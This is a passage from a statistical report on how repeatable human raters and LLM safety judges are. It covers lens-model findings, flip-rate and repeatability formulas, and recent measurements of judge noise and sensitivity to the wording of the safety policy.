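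The earlier padlock example shows where equal weights can go wrong. The grader's weights were 3 for giving steps, 2 for naming a product and −1 for a warning, while the panel's were 4, 0 and −2. If the three features are independent and equally variable, the grader model's predictions correlate .84 with those of the panel's model. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 do slightly worse, at .77, because they include product names, which the panel ignores. Dropping product names and keeping the other two weights raises the correlation to .95. The choice of features mattered more here than the weights, but choosing them well required knowing what the panel cared about.

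A formula gets a higher correlation when it puts cases in the right order. Dawes defended using correlations by arguing that most social choices are comparative, such as picking the best applicants for a fixed number of places. A safety evaluation, however, often has to report how many responses are unsafe. Equal weights can rank the responses, but someone still has to set the cut-off for "unsafe" from past verdicts or reference labels. A model fitted to a grader's verdicts approximates the grader's own cut-off, whether or not that cut-off is right.

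### The dispute over the loan officers

In 1979 Dawes knew of one published exception to the rule that models are more accurate than the judges they are built from. In 1976 Libby had asked 43 loan officers, from small banks in Illinois and large ones in Philadelphia, to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers used five financial ratios that they had requested. On average they classified 44.4 firms correctly (74%), and their models classified 43.3 correctly (72%). The difference was statistically significant, and 77% of the officers did better than their models. Libby suggested that modelling might fail when highly skilled judges predict a highly reliable outcome.

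Goldberg replied the same year with a different explanation. Many of the ratios were badly skewed, with similar values for most firms and extreme ones for a few. A regression gives each unit of a ratio the same weight, so a few extreme firms can dominate the fit. Suppose most firms have a ratio between 1 and 3 and one has a ratio of 40. A loan officer probably regards the 40 as very good, much like a 6, but the regression treats it as many times better. Goldberg rescaled the ratios to remove the skew and refitted the models, and 72% of the models were then more accurate than their officers.

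Goldberg's reanalysis seems the better guide, because his reason for rescaling came from the ratios themselves and did not depend on whether the experts or the models did better. But the gap was small in both analyses. It was about one firm in 60 in the original, and Kaufmann and Wittmann put the models' advantage in the reanalysed data at .03. An analyst's choice of scale was enough to turn a small loss into a small gain, so a single result of this size, in either direction, is weak evidence about whether modelling works.

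Safety features can have the same problem. Response length and the number of chemicals named are both likely to be skewed, and a grader may not find a response that names thirty chemicals ten times as alarming as one that names three. An evaluator can check for this without reference labels by testing whether rescaling a feature improves predictions of the grader's verdicts on responses not used to fit the model.

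Dawes added that the simplest formula, the ratio of assets to liabilities alone, did best. It classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly (80%), and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

### What the weighted sum missed

Goldberg could not identify the valid information behind his clinicians' small positive C. He later tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly applied to the MMPI. Only one was related to the part of the diagnoses that a linear formula left unexplained, which is no more than chance would produce.

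Decades later, Ganzach (1997) reanalysed Meehl's ratings in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* to test whether clinicians gave extra weight to a patient's most alarming score. Two patients might have the same average score on two equally important scales, one with moderate scores on both and the other with a very high score on one and a low score on the other. A weighted sum gives them the same rating, but a clinician who gives extra weight to the worst score rates the second patient as more disturbed. To measure this effect, Ganzach added one term to each clinician's model, the scatter of a patient's scores around that patient's average.

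The scatter term was statistically significant for 25 of the 29 clinicians. The four exceptions were all among the 16 trainees, and the 13 staff psychologists relied on scatter more heavily than the trainees did. So most of these clinicians did judge nonlinearly, as they had always said. But this made very little difference to their ratings. The models explained 58% of the variance in the average clinician's ratings, and scatter contributed about one percentage point of that. Relying more on scatter also didn't make the staff psychologists noticeably more accurate. Their mean validity was .285, and the trainees' was .281.

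A second analysis was more favourable to the clinicians. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, measured scatter separately for the scales linked to psychosis and those linked to neurosis, and added both measures to the best linear formula for predicting the diagnoses. When the weights were estimated on one set of patients and tested on another, the added measures raised validity from .44 to .46. With the two sets swapped, validity rose from .41 to .45. The clinicians who relied most on these two kinds of scatter also tended to have the highest C, so reliance on scatter explains much of what Goldberg's linear models left out.

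The rules may have worked because, under the classification then in use, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, however mild the others were. Hospital staff had seen many of the patients' MMPI results before diagnosing them, so the diagnoses could have reflected the clinicians' habits. But Ganzach found that the rules held at least as well for the 300 patients whose diagnoses were known to be free of this problem.

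An improvement of .02 to .04 is about as large as the .03 gained by replacing the typical clinician with a model. But not everything nonlinear in a judgement is valid. Ganzach had found a third nonlinear rule in the clinicians' ratings, and it did not help to predict the diagnoses.

Safety grading probably has a similar structure, because one dangerous detail can make a response unsafe. A response with nine vague steps and one exact quantity may deserve a worse score than a response with ten moderately detailed steps, but a feature that records the average level of detail would hide the difference. If coders also record how dangerous the worst single detail is, a weighted sum can include that as another feature.

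### The gains across many tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth drew their 259 tasks, with nearly 320,000 individual judgements, from 78 papers published over five decades. Mean validity was .55 for the judges and .64 for the models of them. The gap of .09 was three times what Goldberg found, but most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and in 200 of them the judges were novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann applied stricter rules, leaving out studies in which the judges received feedback or could learn as they went, on the grounds that people seldom get such help in practice. Their 35 studies covered 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges, and the pooled gain was .07.

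Both reviews found a much smaller gain for experts than for novices:

| Judges | Mean gain, Karelaia and Hogarth | Mean gain, Kaufmann and Wittmann |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | .01 (27 tasks) | .03 (32 tasks) |
| Novices | .11 (200 tasks) | .12 (20 tasks) |

The top row is the relevant one for modelling a toxicologist's verdicts. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experience lets judges use information that a linear model of them can't capture, which fits the higher C they found among experts. They did not test the models on new cases either, so even .01 may be too high. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's review, the 95% confidence interval for experts runs from −.07 to .10, so a small loss is possible.

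Kaufmann and Wittmann reply that their credibility intervals support the models even where the confidence intervals include zero. A credibility interval estimates how much the true gain varies from task to task, not how precisely the average is known. For experts it runs from .03 to .03, which implies that the true gain is the same for every task. That is hard to believe when the results for single tasks range from −.19 to .73.

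The two highest results, .73 and .67, come from one study by Gorman and colleagues in which eight students predicted people's scores on an attitude scale. Kaufmann and Wittmann weight each task by its number of judges, so these results have a limited effect on the pooled gain, which would be about .06 without them. They have a larger effect within psychology, where the average gain would drop from .14 to about .04 without them. The median of the 52 results is .04, which is probably a better estimate than the mean of the gain a new user of the method should expect.

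The number of tasks on which the models outperformed the experts is also a little uncertain. Kaufmann and Wittmann write that it was 42 of 52, but their list of results contains 35 gains, 11 losses and six zeros. Some of the zeros may be tiny gains hidden by rounding, but counting all six as gains would bring the total only to 41. On any count, the models did better than the experts considerably more often than they did worse.

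Four of the six gains of zero are for weather forecasters predicting temperature and rainfall. Karelaia and Hogarth cite the same study as a case of extraordinarily accurate judgement, so there may have been almost nothing for a model to correct. The gain for Einhorn's three pathologists was −.01 because their severity ratings had no validity for a model to preserve. A gain near zero is therefore weak evidence by itself of whether a grader is accurate.

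Kaufmann and Wittmann also report higher estimates. A standard correction for unpublished studies adds 12 hypothetical tasks and raises the pooled gain from .07 to .10. Correcting for measurement error and similar flaws in a subset of the tasks raises it to .23, and in that analysis experts appear to gain more than novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann regard the corrected figures as more accurate but warn that the two analyses use different samples. The corrected figures estimate the gain with better measurements than the studies had, so an evaluator who has to work with ordinary verdicts and imperfect reference labels has more reason to plan around the uncorrected figure.

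The gain also varied with the standard of correctness. It was .08 where the standard was an objective outcome such as a bankruptcy or a temperature, .07 where it was a test score and .03 where it was another person's judgement. Reference labels from an expert panel are a standard of this last kind, for which the review has only four tasks, with gains between −.05 and .15. The −.05 came from a study of 40 general practitioners who decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant. Their own decisions matched a guideline expert's better than their models' predictions did.

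## Measuring how repeatable a grader is

The grader's repeatability of .75 in the lens model example was an assumption. To estimate a real grader's repeatability, evaluators have to ask the grader to judge some responses again.

### Designing a repeat study

A random sample of the evaluation's responses is the safest choice, because the grader's average repeatability on it estimates the average for the whole evaluation. If the sample contains too few ambiguous responses to study, evaluators can add more, provided they correct for this afterwards. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) used 150 clear and 150 ambiguous cases from ASSEBench, a collection of records of AI agents' actions in which about 10% of cases are ambiguous. Suppose a judge's repeated verdicts differ on 2% of clear cases and 12% of ambiguous ones. They would then differ on 7% of cases in a half-and-half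 sample, but on 3% in the original mix.

Two verdicts per case are enough to estimate how often a grader disagrees with itself on average. With a fixed budget, repeating many cases once is therefore better than repeating a few cases many times. If the two verdicts differ on 9.5% of 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 14%. With 1,000 cases, it narrows to about 8% to 11%. Finding out which cases are unstable takes more repeats, perhaps ten or more for each.

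A human rater who remembers calling the padlock response unsafe may do so again just to be consistent, which makes her look more repeatable than she is. Evaluators should mix the repeats with new responses, change the order and hide the earlier verdicts. Hoffman's judges waited several days between sessions, but a shocking response may stay in memory longer than a set of test scores. If the wait is too long, the rater's policy may change as she reads new guidelines or gets used to the material. A few weeks seems a reasonable compromise, though this is an untested rule of thumb.

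When a rater's policy changes, the changed verdicts often go mostly in one direction. If the changes are only noise, verdicts should switch from safe to unsafe about as often as from unsafe to safe. Among 60 changed verdicts, a split of 31 to 29 looks like noise, whereas 48 switches to unsafe and 12 to safe suggest that the rater has become stricter. McNemar's test calculates how likely an imbalance at least that large would be by chance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) applies the test to paired verdicts from different model judges.

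For a model judge, each repeat should be a fresh call, so that the earlier verdict isn't part of the text the model reads. Evaluators should otherwise keep the settings of the real evaluation:

- the exact model version
- the whole prompt, including the safety policy and the order of any options
- the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is (0 switches it off)
- the output format, the length limit and the rule for extracting the verdict

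Some services store a model judge's replies and return the saved copy when an identical request arrives, which can make the judge look more repeatable than it is. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, suggests adding a meaningless string to each prompt so that every request looks new. Replies without a usable verdict are another problem. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, they made up about 24% of one judge's replies, mostly because the replies hit the length limit. Forcing an output format almost eliminated these failures. Evaluators should count any that remain as a separate outcome, since dropping them could hide the judge's least stable cases.

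### From disagreements to flip rates

If a grader judges 1,000 responses twice and gives different verdicts on 95 of them, the disagreement rate is 9.5%. The flip rate, e, is the chance that a single verdict differs from the one the grader usually gives on that response.

Two verdicts on a case differ when exactly one of them is a flip. The chance that the first flips and the second doesn't is e(1 − e), and the reverse is equally likely. If both flip, they agree with each other and nobody notices. So

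disagreement rate = 2e(1 − e)

If every case has the same flip rate e, then 2e(1 − e) = .095, which gives e = .05, so the grader departs from its usual verdict 5% of the time. The other solution, e = .95, is impossible because a flip is by definition the less common verdict. The calculation also assumes that the two verdicts are independent, which has to be checked separately.

A grader's average noise variance is half its disagreement rate. If a grader labels a case unsafe in a share p of repeats, the chance that two verdicts differ is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the noise variance of p(1 − p). A disagreement rate of 9.5% therefore means an average noise variance of .0475, even if the flip rate varies between cases.

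Repeatability, the stable share of the variance, follows from this:

repeatability = 1 − noise variance ÷ total variance

If 30% of verdicts are "unsafe", the total variance is .3 × .7 = .21 and repeatability is 1 − .0475 ÷ .21, or about .77. If only 5% are "unsafe", the total variance is .05 × .95 = .0475 and repeatability is zero. The grader agrees with itself 90.5% of the time in both evaluations, but in the second, every "unsafe" verdict could be a random flip on a response it usually calls safe.

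Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two sets of labels, behaves the same way. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, one of which is hate speech. One annotator finds it and the other labels every post harmless. They agree on 99% of the posts, but their kappa is 0. Reporting both percentage agreement and kappa therefore makes sense. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) does this for repeated runs of model judges, using Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two verdicts per case.

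When graders give scores instead of labels, evaluators can calculate the variance of the repeated scores for each case and average it over cases. For each variance, they should divide the sum of squared differences from the mean by the number of repeats minus one, because they estimate the grader's policy from the same few scores. The model judge's five padlock scores (4, 6, 3, 7 and 5) give 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, and the human rater's two scores (3 and 7) give 8 ÷ 1 = 8. Estimates from single cases are very rough, so evaluators should use the average. If the average is 2 and the variance of all the scores is 8, repeatability is 1 − 2 ÷ 8 = .75.

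### Why a few cases produce most of the flips

Flip rates usually differ between cases. The padlock response flips often because its average score is only one point below the cut-off. A response that averages 1 would flip only if its score rose five points.

Two hypothetical graders can have the same disagreement rate but different average flip rates. Grader A flips 5% of the time on every case, while grader B never flips on 800 of 1,000 cases and flips 39% of the time on the other 200. Both have a disagreement rate of about 9.5%, but B's average flip rate is 7.8%. The 5% that the formula gives is therefore a minimum. The maximum is 9.5%, which would occur if all the disagreement came from cases where the grader flips half the time.

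Grading each case ten times would distinguish the two graders, because A would give at least one dissenting verdict on about 40% of cases and B on about 20%.

Real model judges look more like B. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on comparisons of two answers, testing general quality rather than safety. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two verdicts on the same comparison differed 4.9% of the time. The rate was about 40% among comparisons where the verdict changed at least once, so all the disagreement came from about 12% of the comparisons. If every comparison had been equally likely to flip, roughly 22% would have changed at least once.

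*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar pattern with 50 repeats on each of 29 tasks. Two small OpenAI models picked the better of two good answers at temperature 1. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians for the two judges were only 4% and 6%. About three tasks in ten never produced a flip, and 28% had flip rates above 20%.

The estimated flip rate of a single case is the number of minority verdicts divided by the number of repeats. For the padlock response, that is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. Estimates from so few repeats are unreliable. A case with a true flip rate of 20% has a 33% chance of getting the same verdict in all five repeats, and an 11% chance of getting the same verdict in all ten if there are ten repeats.

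One way to save runs is to judge every sampled case five times, then run more repeats only on those where the verdicts differed or the average score was near the cut-off. Evaluators should estimate the flip rate for these cases from the new runs alone. The first five runs will tend to overstate it, because the cases were picked partly for having flipped. The clear cases can share one pooled estimate.

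### What repeated calls can detect in a model judge

Repeated calls with one prompt detect only the variation that occurs while everything under the evaluators' control stays the same.

| Source of variation | Do repeated calls with one prompt detect it? | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of text | Yes | Noise |
| Nondeterministic computation at temperature 0 | Yes | Noise |
| Wording of the prompt or the safety policy | No | Policy difference |
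| Order of the options | No | Policy difference |
| Model version | No, unless the provider changes it during the study | Policy difference |

Switching off sampling doesn't guarantee identical verdicts, because the computation is nondeterministic. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process several users' requests together, and the make-up of the batch can affect that order. When two pieces of text are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning may then differ too. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their components, other users' requests can also affect which components handle it. Ayyagari considers these the likely causes of the flips but did not isolate them.

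The other three sources change the judge's policy. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng et al., 2026) treats a verdict as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the response, the evaluation rules and the mode of judging (scoring one answer or comparing two). Repeated calls with the same prompt sample from one distribution, but a new prompt can produce a different one. A judge that gives the same verdict every time it sees a given prompt may therefore still give a different verdict when the prompt changes.

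Whether a difference counts as noise depends partly on what the evaluators choose to vary. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between repeats, so the flip rates include order effects. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50% in that design, although its behaviour would be perfectly predictable. One of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the first answer on 21 of the 29 tasks. The order effect is bias if the real evaluation uses a fixed order. If the real evaluation also shuffles the order, evaluators can reasonably define the policy as the average over both orders and count the order effect as noise.

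The published names for these measures can be misleading. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which tests six judges on about 350 safety prompts, uses "self-consistency" to mean giving the same verdict across paraphrases and translations, which is a test of policy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports "instability" scores of about .38 for a small Qwen judge on hard cases, and these scores hardly changed as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The higher temperature should have increased sampling noise, so the scores probably reflect stable features of the judge's behaviour, which is also the paper's interpretation.

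"Flip rate" has two meanings. Ayyagari uses it for the chance that two verdicts on the same case differ, while Yagubyan uses it, as this report does, for the share of verdicts in the minority. If 10% of the verdicts on a case are in the minority, two verdicts will differ 18% of the time, so figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### Measurements of safety judges

Weng and colleagues provide the most useful figures for safety grading, because they measured noise and sensitivity to wording on the same cases. Each judge read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then labelled the behaviour safe or unsafe. They ran the same prompt three times at temperature 0 and calculated how often two verdicts differed. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning and compared the new verdicts with the judge's majority verdict under the original wording. All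 three human annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved six aspects of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk it allowed.

The table shows the disagreement rate under the identical prompt, then how many percentage points more often verdicts changed under the rewrites. A negative number means verdicts changed less often under the rewrites.

| Judge | Cases | Identical prompt | Added by all equivalent rewrites | Added by moving exceptions to the front |
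|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

All five judges had some noise with sampling switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large frontier model among them, was nearly as noisy as GPT-5.4-mini. Using six reruns instead of three changed the noise estimates by at most 0.4 points.

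In an evaluation where half of the verdicts are "unsafe", a disagreement rate of 6.8% corresponds to a repeatability of .86, and a rate of 0.7% corresponds to .99. A model fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts would therefore have almost no noise to remove.

A repeatable judge can still be sensitive to wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always gave the same verdict when the identical prompt was repeated, but equivalent rewrites of the prompt changed several per cent of their verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed often under the rewrites, but almost as often when the prompt stayed the same. An evaluator who tested only the rewrites would have mistaken this random variation for sensitivity to wording.

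Wording also affected verdicts on clear cases, so repeating only borderline cases would be a poor way to look for this effect. Weng and colleagues counted a case as clear if ASSEBench's strict and lenient human labels for it agreed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rewrites raised the share of changed verdicts by 3.6 percentage points on ASSEBench as a whole and by 3.3 points on the clear cases alone. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the increases were 3.6 and 3.7 points.

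The researchers also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should change verdicts. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. The largest effect they found from an equivalent rewrite was 10.4 points, for Gemini 3 Flash when the sentence structure changed. That is less than a third of the effect of the lenient policy on the same judge, which changed 35% of its verdicts. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

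That judge's 7.6 points in the table exclude pairs in which the reply to the rewritten policy was malformed. Counting all of those pairs as changed verdicts would raise the figure to 26.6.

Results for one safety policy may not carry over to another. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewrites under the main policy but the most affected under a second one. Evaluators should therefore test the prompt they intend to use. Weng and colleagues' formula gives a sample size of about 185 cases for detecting a rise of five percentage points above a baseline disagreement rate of 5%, and about 477 for a rise of three points.

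*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), an older study of safety judges, also found that judges can be inconsistent across repeated runs of the same task and that larger models are not always better. It mainly studied how superficial features of a response affect the verdict.

### Temperature, output format and the choice of cases

Raising the temperature usually makes a judge noisier. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which repeated verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. If every case had the same flip rate, 70% agreement would mean a flip rate of about 18%.

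*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a similar rise for scores. A model judge scored 30 responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the responses equally well at every temperature, correlating about .88 with the intended level of sycophancy. This is limited reassurance, because averaging five scores removed much of the noise and the responses came from three widely separated levels.

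A grader's repeatability also depends on its output format. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two model judges check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. The researchers collected each verdict five times and measured repeatability as the average agreement over all ten pairs. The judges were most repeatable when they gave a verdict without an explanation. Asking for verdicts on all the criteria in one call lowered repeatability in seven of eight comparisons.

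Zhang and colleagues also found scores from 0 to 10 more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, but their measure favours scores. It counts two scores that differ by one point as 90% agreement, and two different true-or-false verdicts as 0%. For example, the five padlock scores differ from each other by two points on average, which gives 80% agreement. A cutoff of 6 turns the same scores into three "safe" and two "unsafe" labels, and only four of the ten pairs agree.

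A judge's noise also depends on what it judges, so a figure from another evaluation is a poor substitute for a repeat study. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a disagreement rate of 0.7% on Weng and colleagues' safety cases and 0.13% in Ayyagari's main test on Arena-Hard, where it compared ten models' answers with those of a much older model. In a pilot on 80 of the same prompts, where it compared two models from the Gemini 2.5 family, the rate was about 2.9%. The pilot also used a different output format, so the choice of answers may not explain the whole gap. In the main test, rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across the four judges and the benchmarks, all at temperature 0.

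### Human raters and stable disagreement

There is less evidence on how repeatable people are in safety grading. Hoffman's judge of intelligence was highly repeatable, but he worked from neat profiles, not free text about weapons or self-harm. Language researchers call a rater's consistency with their own earlier ratings intra-annotator agreement. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran studied it for hate speech in 2023, looking at the influence of time and of working in a second language. Evaluators running a repeat study should record when each session takes place and whether the grader is working in a second language.

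Agreement between different raters is measured much more often than repeatability. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of .50 among people who sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neutral. This suggests a rough minimum for their repeatability. If raters' noise is independent, two raters can't agree with each other more closely than they agree with themselves on average, so their repeatability on the same measure should average at least about .5. It could be far higher, because perfectly repeatable raters could also have a kappa of .50 if they disagreed about what counts as hateful.

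Some disagreement seems to persist however carefully people consider a case. In *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), a report on a shared hate speech task, annotators met to discuss the guidelines and borderline posts but often still could not agree. Practice can remove other disagreements. Annotators in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* labelled posts in pairs, and their average agreement rose from about 69% to 93% by the fourth round. They may have come to share an interpretation of hate speech, or each may have become more consistent. Distinguishing these explanations would require each annotator to label the same posts more than once.

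Stable disagreement can also follow differences between groups. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), a case study of individual differences in labelling hate speech, notes that many factors influence how people perceive it. Google researchers built the DICES dataset to study such differences in safety ratings. It contains chatbot conversations that many people rated for safety and information about the raters' backgrounds.

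A repeat study can separate this kind of disagreement from noise. In a hypothetical panel of 20 raters, ten belong to the group that a cruel joke targets. Over many repeats, each of those ten labels the joke unsafe 90% of the time, and each of the others does so 20% of the time. Across the panel, 55% of verdicts are "unsafe", with a variance of .55 × .45, or about .25. The noise variance is .9 × .1 = .09 in the targeted group and .2 × .8 = .16 in the other, an average of .125. So about half of the variance is noise, and the rest is a stable difference between the groups. With only one verdict from each rater, an evaluator who assumed that all raters shared one policy would count all of the variance as noise.

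More repeats would average out the noise but leave the difference between the groups unchanged. A single model fitted to the pooled verdicts would predict .55 and label the joke unsafe, unless the analyst gave it separate terms for each grader. With eight raters from the targeted group and twelve from the other, the average would fall to .48 and the label would become "safe", although no rater had changed their policy.

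## Checking that the noise is independent

A repeat study measures how much noise a grader's verdicts contain. Whether a fitted grader model can safely discard that noise depends on what the noise is related to. "Independent noise" can refer to any of five conditions, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Requirement | If it fails | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The noise averages zero at every feature value | The fitted weights absorb the noise | Compare repeated verdicts at each level of a feature |
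| The noise is unrelated to the reference labels, given the features | Discarding it loses valid information | Correlate the grader's residuals with the panel's |
| The noise in one verdict is unrelated to the noise in the next | The verdicts carry less information than their number suggests | Examine the residuals in grading order |
| Noise in coding the features is unrelated to noise in the verdicts | The model seems to predict the grader better than it does | Code the features in a separate call |
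| Different graders' errors are unrelated | Pooled verdicts look more certain than they are | Correlate the errors between graders |

### Noise that lines up with a feature

By definition, a grader's noise averages zero over many repeats of the same case. But evaluators usually have only one verdict per response, and the noise in those verdicts can correlate with a feature. Suppose they sort the responses by topic, and a rater reaches all those about chemicals late on a Friday, when she is tired and scores everything a point too low. If her policy adds two points for naming a chemical, the regression will find a weight of about one. Grading more responses in the same way would only make the wrong weight look more precise.

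To check for this, she can grade some responses again, in random order and on other days. Suppose 200 responses that name a chemical average 4.0 the first time and 4.9 on the repeat, while 200 others average 3.1 and 3.2. If the noise variance is 2, the difference between two verdicts has a variance of 4, and the average difference over 200 cases has a standard error of √(4/200), or 0.14. Chance could easily explain the change of 0.1, but the change of 0.9 is far too large. Shuffling the responses before grading prevents the problem.

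Missing verdicts can have the same effect. If a model judge tends to exceed its length limit on gruesome responses, mostly on runs where it would have given a high score, the remaining verdicts on those responses will be too lenient.

The noise may still be larger at some feature values than at others. For example, a rater may be more erratic about responses that give steps. A regression will find the right weights on average as long as her noise on those responses averages zero, but the usual standard errors will be somewhat wrong.

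### Noise that predicts the reference labels

Noise in the strict sense, such as a rater's passing mood, carries no information about whether a response is dangerous, so it can be related to the reference labels only if it has influenced them. If the panel sees a rater's verdict before deciding, or the evaluators define the correct label as a majority vote that includes hers, her noise affects the labels and she looks more accurate than she is.

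A more common problem is that the residual also contains parts of the grader's policy that the model doesn't capture, some of which may be valid. The test is C, the correlation between the grader's residuals and the panel's.

Estimating C well takes many reference labels. With 200 responses, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about .07, so an observed C of .05 is compatible with values from about −.09 to .19. A range that wide may not settle whether the fitted model is more accurate than the grader, since the break-even value of C can be as low as .06. Cutting the standard error to .03 takes about 1,100 reference labels.

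If C is clearly positive, repeated verdicts help find the cause. When a grader's average residual over several repeats predicts the panel's residual, she is reliably reacting to something valid, and the evaluators should look for a missing feature. When the difference between her original verdict and a later repeat predicts the panel's label, the original verdict has probably influenced the panel.

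### Flips near the cut-off

In the repeat studies of model judges, most of the flips came from a minority of cases. Independent noise of constant size produces this pattern once a cut-off turns scores into labels, so the pattern alone does not show that one flip made another more likely.

Suppose a judge forms an unrounded score for each response, with bell-shaped noise that always has a standard deviation of 1.4. A response counts as unsafe if its score is at least 5.5, which rounds to 6 or more.

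| Policy on the underlying scale | Distance below the cut-off | Chance of an "unsafe" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 36% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 4.5 | less than 0.1% |

The same noise flips 36% of the verdicts on one response and almost none on another. The flips are still independent, because after an "unsafe" verdict on the first response, the chance of another on the next run remains 36%. Dependence would show in the order of the verdicts. If ten repeats give five "safe" verdicts followed by five "unsafe" ones, something probably changed halfway. If the verdicts were independent, five of each would fall into two unbroken blocks less than 1% of the time.

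*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses an underlying scale of this kind for comparisons of two answers. The scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one verdict's probability to the other's. The log-odds are the sum of the judges' shared preference on that comparison, each judge's own tendency, the effects of conditions such as answer order, and leftover noise. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.6%.

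### From one verdict to the next

Suppose a rater labels 1,000 responses in 20 batches of 50, and her severity shifts slightly from one batch to the next. Any two scores from the same batch are then slightly correlated, say at .05. If scores have a variance of 8, shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points are enough to produce this correlation.

To see what the correlation costs, take the average of m verdicts that each have variance v and correlate ρ with one another. The variance of their sum has m terms of size v, one for each verdict, and m(m − 1) terms of size ρv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by m² gives

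variance of the average = (v ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is 1 when the verdicts are independent. With batches of 50 and a correlation of .05, it is 1 + 49 × .05 = 3.45. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent verdicts that would give an equally precise average, is 1,000 ÷ 3.45, or about 290. If 30% of the verdicts are "unsafe", the 95% margin of error is about 5.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for 1,000 independent verdicts.

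Shorter sittings help if each has its own independent shift. At the same correlation of .05, a hundred sittings of ten verdicts would be worth about 690 independent verdicts. A single sitting, however long, would never be worth more than 1 ÷ .05 = 20, because all its verdicts would share the same shift.

Shifts shared within a batch affect the fitted model's weights less than the estimated overall share of unsafe responses if the evaluators assign responses to batches at random. Each batch's shift then applies to responses both with and without a warning, so it largely cancels when the regression compares them. If each batch covers a single topic, the shifts don't cancel when the regression compares topics, so they affect the weight for topic in full.

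Raters also react to the item they have just seen. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, predicted each worker's verdict from the expert label for the same item and the worker's previous verdict. If only the current item matters, the previous verdict should get a weight of zero. In a task about which of two events came first, excluding workers who gave the same answer every time, the odds of a given answer were about 40% lower if the worker had just given it. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the odds were about 17% lower.

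Workers may expect the answers to alternate, a form of the gambler's fallacy, or a strong item may make the next one look weak by contrast. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Mathur and colleagues cite evidence that asylum judges and loan officers also commit the gambler's fallacy.

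The effect was reversed when workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, where a high score tended to raise the next one. The weight on the previous score was .03 for reliable workers, compared with .19 for workers who failed the quality checks. Among the reliable workers, it fell from .044 in the first third of a session to .015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale.

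Averaging over workers did not remove the bias from the preceding translation. Individual workers scored a translation 0.18 standard deviations higher when it followed a good one than when it followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers still left a gap of 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. If each rater gets a separate random order, the effect differs between raters and averages out.

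The evidence on fatigue is weaker. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 people who each received a batch of 50 tweets in random order. Annotators labelled the fiftieth tweet hateful about 2.8 percentage points less often than the first, and offensive about 4.5 points less often. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom, but they could not test the cause. They also could not rule out that milder tweets came near the end of the batches, because each tweet appeared in the same position for every annotator who saw it.

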